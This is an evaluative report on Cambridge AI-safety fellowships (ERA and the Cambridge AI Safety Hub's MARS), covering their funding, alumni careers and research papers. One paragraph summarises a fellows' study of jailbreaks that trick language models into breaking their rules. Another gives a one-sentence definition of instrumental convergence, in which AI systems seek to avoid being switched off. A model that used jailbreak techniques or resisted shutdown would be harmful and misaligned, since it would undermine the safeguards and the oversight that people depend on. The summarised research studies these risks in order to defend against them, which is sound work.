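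But accepting Open Philanthropy's money also made it harder to get money from the Infrastructure Fund. In 2021 the fund adopted a tentative policy of turning down organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to apply for more. It wanted to avoid duplicating work, and to avoid giving a group more in total than Open Philanthropy had intended. Daniel and colleagues allowed exceptions, for instance for an urgent opportunity or a purpose that Open Philanthropy did not cover. They also admitted that groups with large budgets "would ideally be supported by multiple funders", which the policy made less likely. The policy applied to CERI by default within months of its first grant from the fund.

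The Infrastructure Fund was itself not very independent. Donations to it had fallen in 2021 while its grants more than doubled, and it expected to need large donors to fill a gap of over $3 million a year. Open Philanthropy had already given it $500,000, and also recommended $7,783,000 over two years for it and its sister, the Long-Term Future Fund, to pass on to others. A group that moved from Open Philanthropy to either fund would still have relied partly on Open Philanthropy's money. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a new Transformative AI Fund has since replaced the Long-Term Future Fund.

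The most obvious danger is that the funder loses interest. ERA would then have to replace nearly all its known income. It recruits several months before each round, so it might also have to decide whether to open applications before it knew if it had another funder.

A subtler danger is that a group adopts its funder's priorities. The January 2024 grant was for a fellowship on risks from advanced AI, whereas the previous one covered existential risks in general. ERA did not mention its funder when it explained why it had dropped the other subjects. It may well have made the decision alone and then asked for money to carry it out. But an organisation with one major funder has good reason to propose what that funder is likely to accept, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed its focus for that reason or because it changed its mind.

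Open Philanthropy also gave £686,000 to Pivotal Research for its fellowships, and $244,728 to the University of Chicago for the programme to which ERA had sent its non-AI applicants. Because it funds several programmes, it can compare them, and the cuts to ERA's grants suggest that it kept track of what the fellowship needed. But if it misjudges what makes a good fellowship, it may make the same mistake with all of them. Neither ERA nor CAISH appears to have replied publicly to this concern, and Open Philanthropy has not explained how it would end its support for them.

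Meridian's money should last until about September 2027 if the three years began when Open Philanthropy made the grant. C2D3's *ERA*, a notice from the university's centre for data science, advertised ERA's summer 2026 round as "fully funded", but no published grant names that round. ERA will need £300,000 to £350,000 for stipends alone in the winter 2027 round, and it has not said publicly who will provide it.

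## What became of the participants

Neither ERA nor CAISH appears to have published a count of where its former participants now work. The organisers give totals and pick out successes. Some participants have thanked the programmes in their papers, and many have public profiles that show where they went next.

### What the organisers report

ERA's total of more than 200 researchers is believable. The summer rounds from 2021 to 2025 took about 10, 24, 31, 28 and 30 people, or 123 in all. If the two rounds of 2026 were about as large, the total would be around 185, and ERA's newer programmes on security and biosecurity could account for the rest. The total shows only how big ERA has become, not what its fellows went on to do.

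ERA also says that its alumni "now lead work at" RAND, an American think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and their employers, including two at RAND and three at the institute, but it gives no job titles, so readers cannot tell whether any of them lead work there. ERA chose these 27, fewer than one in seven of its fellows, because they work on risks from advanced AI. The list does not show how many of the others do similar work.

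Some of ERA's descriptions are too generous. It says that Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, "led the International Report on AI Safety". She held a good position eighteen months after her summer fellowship, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists her in the secretariat, which organised the work. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the report. The list of 27 is also out of date. It still has Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, while ERA's profile of her says she has moved to Microsoft.

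When the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised MARS 2.0 in late 2024, it said that earlier participants had published preprints and at least one paper at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. By the following spring, it had added NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and ControlConf, a meeting on AI control. It did not name the papers or say whether it was counting those from conference workshops, which accept shorter and less finished work. It has also not said how many MARS participants found jobs in AI safety, although that was its stated goal in 2025.

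The best survey is from 2022, when CERI and two similar programmes, at Stanford and in Switzerland, asked their fellows the same questions at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last, but only 25 people's first and last answers could be matched. At the start, fellows on average gave themselves about an 80 per cent chance of spending at least five years in work closely related to reducing existential risk, and this average had not risen by the end. Fellows thought they had gained slightly more research skill than an academic internship would have given them, but they felt no more comfortable taking on a large research project.

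Participants rated their enjoyment of the summer between 8 and 9 out of 10, but enjoyment is a poor guide to results. One CERI fellow rated the programme 7 out of 10 for enjoyment but 1 out of 10 for gain in research skill, and reported losing 200 hours, about half the programme, to organisational problems.

Nobody seems to have tracked these fellows systematically. In 2023 ERA's organisers estimated that about 80 per cent of earlier fellows were still doing something relevant to existential risk, and that about 60 per cent were doing research on it. They relied on personal contact and quick web searches, and most of the alumni were still studying at the time. When ERA published six alumni stories from its early rounds, it said it was also evaluating its impact in-house and might publish the results. It does not appear to have published them.

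MATS has shown that better figures are possible. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61 per cent of the participants in its extension were working full time on AI safety within five months, and another 22 per cent were doing some safety work. These figures are also flattering, because MATS had already selected these people for further support. But they are much more useful than a list of successes because they cover a defined group at a defined time.

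### The research

Papers are better evidence than totals, because anyone can read them and the acknowledgements often show what a programme contributed.

In 2022 Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney spent their CERI fellowship studying how companies that make DNA for laboratories screen their orders, since someone could try to order the pieces of a dangerous virus such as smallpox. They asked whether the existing screening guidance was technically feasible, and reviewed the methods in use and under development. They compared checking each order against a list of known dangerous sequences with using machine learning to predict what a sequence would do, which might catch dangerous sequences that are on no list. CSER, whose researcher Lalitha Sundaram mentored them, reported that they had written a policy briefing and were preparing a review paper. The review does not seem to have appeared, but someone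 who worked on SecureDNA, a screening system, thanked the pair for a large list of references.

They had picked a good question. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* describes a blind test of baseline screening in which NIST, the US standards agency, sent the same sequences to the developers of several screening tools. Every tool had sensitivity above 95 per cent and accuracy above 97 per cent, and many of the disagreements were about what counts as a sequence of concern. Screening by function, however, was still unfinished in May 2026, when *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) discussed how to move towards it.

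ERA's *research projects* lists nine papers by fellows from 2023 and 2024. One examines whether different jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules, exploit the same weakness. Nathalie Kirch worked on this question in Cambridge in 2024. She, Severin Field and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods, and trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity which attempts would succeed. The classifiers did well on the methods they had been trained on but often failed on new ones, so different jailbreaks probably work in different ways. A defence built against known jailbreaks may therefore miss new ones.

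Field's own project, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety and had them read a short text on the subject. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, which Field took as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But a single survey cannot show whether unfamiliarity makes experts less worried or whether those who find the subject unconvincing do not bother to learn its vocabulary. Field ran the survey during an ERA Fellowship, which also funded it, so ERA has a strong claim to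 some of the credit.

MARS had a smaller part in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which is about proving that a neural network performs well instead of just testing it on examples. The researchers trained very small networks to pick out the largest of a few numbers, worked out how the networks did it, and used this to prove a minimum level of accuracy. They compared 102 ways of constructing the proof, using networks trained from 151 random starting points, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network. Small errors that add up remain a serious obstacle to doing the same for larger models.

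The Alignment Research Center funded that project, and the researchers credit it with "making it possible at all". They thank MARS for bringing some of them together and for paying for computing and in-person research sprints. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, so the hub's NeurIPS claim probably refers at least partly to it. Later rounds of MARS may well have produced similar papers, but such papers are hard to find without titles or names from the hub.

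Kyle O'Brien, an ERA fellow in 2025, was the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from that summer on models that anyone can download. Developers can train such a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but users can often undo this with a little more training. O'Brien and his colleagues instead filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

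In an unsigned ERA testimonial, a 2025 fellow, evidently O'Brien, says the fellowship had "a big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance*. But O'Brien had recently finished a contract with the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group, and ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists a different summer project, on making models forget. Most of the experiments had therefore probably been done before O'Brien reached Cambridge. The testimonial describes useful help with promoting the research rather than producing it. Advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows persuaded O'Brien to concentrate on getting the work in front of people at the leading AI companies.

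### Where people went

Delaney later worked for ERA as a research manager and is now at IAPS. Pálya was a winter fellow at GovAI from January to April 2026, more than three years after CERI. Catherine Brewer, who studied state surveillance in the same CERI round, now works at Coefficient Giving, ERA's main funder. Such overlaps are likely in a small field, and nothing suggests that Brewer has had any part in ERA's grants. Peter Rautenbach, who studied how flaws in machine learning could raise the risk of nuclear war, is not on ERA's list of alumni.

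Other former fellows were at GovAI with Pálya that winter. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 36 people, including Patrick Fitz and Brandon Sayler from ERA's 2025 round and Heramb Podar from the 2024 round.

Others went on to work for ERA. Jake Charnock, Christina Krawec and Jacob Schaal were fellows in summer 2025. They and Jacob Davies, another former fellow, are now research managers, making up four of the seven managers on ERA's main fellowship. Charnock has also been a MATS fellow and has had research accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. A "Jacob Davis" from ERA, almost certainly Davies, was helping to lead a project when Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised MARS V. The jobs at ERA are weaker evidence of success than jobs elsewhere because ERA both trains people and hires them, though it presumably had other candidates.

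The 2024 round allows a fairer count, since ERA published the names of all 28 fellows. Ten of them are on ERA's later list of alumni or among GovAI's winter fellows.

| Fellow | Subject in 2024 | Later affiliation | New since the fellowship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson Ezell | Risks of deploying AI agents | Harvard University | No |
| Edward Kembery | Access to AI models | GovAI | Yes |
| Pauline Kuss | Governing AI agents | Institute for Law & AI | Yes |
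| Duncan McClements | Punitive damages and insurance | Inference Magazine | Yes |
| Jack Miller | Ethical decisions by language models | Entrepreneur First | Yes |
| Alejandro Ortega | Self-destruct mechanisms for AI chips | Apollo Research | No, already arranged |
| Jai Patel | UK response to a crisis caused by AI agents | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Heramb Podar | Security of openly released models | GovAI (fellowship) | Yes |
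| Tom Reed | Faithfulness of language models | UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Einar Urdshals | How small networks learn algorithms | Timaeus | Yes |

Seven of the 28 fellows, a quarter, have a known affiliation that was not in their fellowship profiles. Another 18 cannot be traced through these lists, but this does not mean that they left the field. Thirteen of the 18 were still students or about to start another degree. Six of the 18 wrote papers that ERA lists, leaving twelve with neither a later position nor a paper on these lists. Looking them up individually would very likely find more who had stayed in AI safety, and perhaps some who had not.

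There is no comparable list for MARS. The hub does not appear to publish participants' names, and the acknowledgements in *Compact Proofs* do not show which of the researchers MARS brought together. A few people from the hub's other activities are easier to follow. Richard Ren, who attended the first bootcamp, is also an ERA alumnus and works at the Center for AI Safety. Chris Leong attended CaMLAB (the second bootcamp) and ARENA (another technical course) before becoming an ERA fellow in 2025. Kembery helped set up the hub's policy work before going to ERA and then GovAI.

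### How much the programmes changed

Both ERA and the hub choose people who already look likely to succeed. In 2022, CERI received more than 650 applications for 24 places. ERA's 2025 fellows included a former American diplomat, a former head of data analytics at Meta, and Puria Radmard, who was already helping to lead a research team with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Many of these people would probably have done well without ERA.

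The fellowship's cost per changed career depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, which ERA's list of alumni doesn't show. Suppose that 80 of every 100 fellows go on to work in the field, as ERA guessed in 2023, and that 70 of those 80 would have done so without the fellowship. The fellowship would then have changed ten careers, at a cost of about £218,000 each, based on about £21,800 a fellow. If only 40 would have done so anyway, the cost would be about £54,500 per changed career.

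The 2022 survey points towards the more expensive end, since fellows arrived already expecting to work on existential risk. A programme that selects committed people can usually do less to increase their commitment. However, the fellows gave their estimates after being accepted, and a rejection might have made them less confident. At the University of Chicago's fellowship that summer, by contrast, about two-thirds of the fellows were new to the movement or the subject, and the organiser saw a dramatic rise in how important they thought it was.

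Credit is also hard to divide between programmes, because some people attend more than one. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants from nine fellowships. Of the 84 from ERA, 8 had done another fellowship beforehand and 17 (about 20 per cent) did one afterwards. The share who did one afterwards was the highest of the nine and almost three times that of MATS. At least five of ERA's 30 fellows in summer 2025 had already attended another programme. GovAI and ERA can both count Pálya as a success, and adding up every programme's successes would count many people more than once.

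Clay thought it did not seem very efficient for so many people to do a second fellowship. This is the closest thing to published criticism of ERA's results, and nobody appears to have published any criticism of MARS's. One reader replied that some people need six months of support to change careers while others need three, and another that MATS and GovAI take more senior people than ERA does. Both points are reasonable, and ERA may be working well as an early step, but later fellowships would then share the credit for the jobs participants eventually get.

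Another reader asked how many alumni now work for the companies building the most advanced AI. Clay's rough estimate for all nine fellowships was 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, not counting those on safety teams. Clay gave no separate figure for ERA. Anyone who thinks these companies are creating the danger would count such careers against the programmes.

Departures are harder to find than successes. ERA's list covers only AI, so it would not include a fellow who went to work for a bank or one who did excellent work on nuclear risk. At least two of the twelve testimonials in *Alumni outcomes* come from six stories that ERA had published earlier, with a warning that they were not a representative sample. ERA reused the two quotations without the names or the warning.

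ERA's best reply is that even a committed person needs time, a mentor and contacts. When the 2022 survey asked fellows what they would otherwise have done, the most common answers included an internship outside the field, research or study on their own, and nothing related to their careers. Many of them therefore spent the summer differently because of the programmes. Fellows who attended in person left with about ten people they could ask for a career favour, compared with four for those who were fully remote. Iyngkarran Kumar, one of the six fellows in ERA's stories, thought it "highly likely" that he would not have had his next job without the fellowship. Another, Sarah, said the same of a joint project on nuclear risk. ERA chose whom to quote, but these claims are worth more than general praise because they are specific and come from people who know their own circumstances.

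The strongest version of the argument is that fellowships bring people into the field sooner. A fellowship that brings someone in a year early is useful even if that person would have arrived eventually, and the year matters more if dangerous AI systems are close.

ERA's organisers also counted it as a success when a fellow tried the field and chose other valuable work. It can be one, since finding out early that one dislikes research may save years. But if staying and leaving both count as success, it is hard to see what would count as failure. The organisers raised this problem in 2023 and asked readers how to tell a real success from a rationalisation.

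ERA could test its effect on careers by following up the applicants who only just missed a place. It scored its interviews in 2023, so it should still know who came close. If those people are now doing much the same work as the fellows, the programme probably changed few careers. With such small numbers the comparison could detect only a large effect, and some of those who missed out will have gone to MATS or GovAI instead. Even so, the comparison would be cheap and far more informative than another set of testimonials. The hub would find this harder, because MARS mentors often choose between good applicants by how well they fit a project. It could start by publishing the titles of the papers it already counts.
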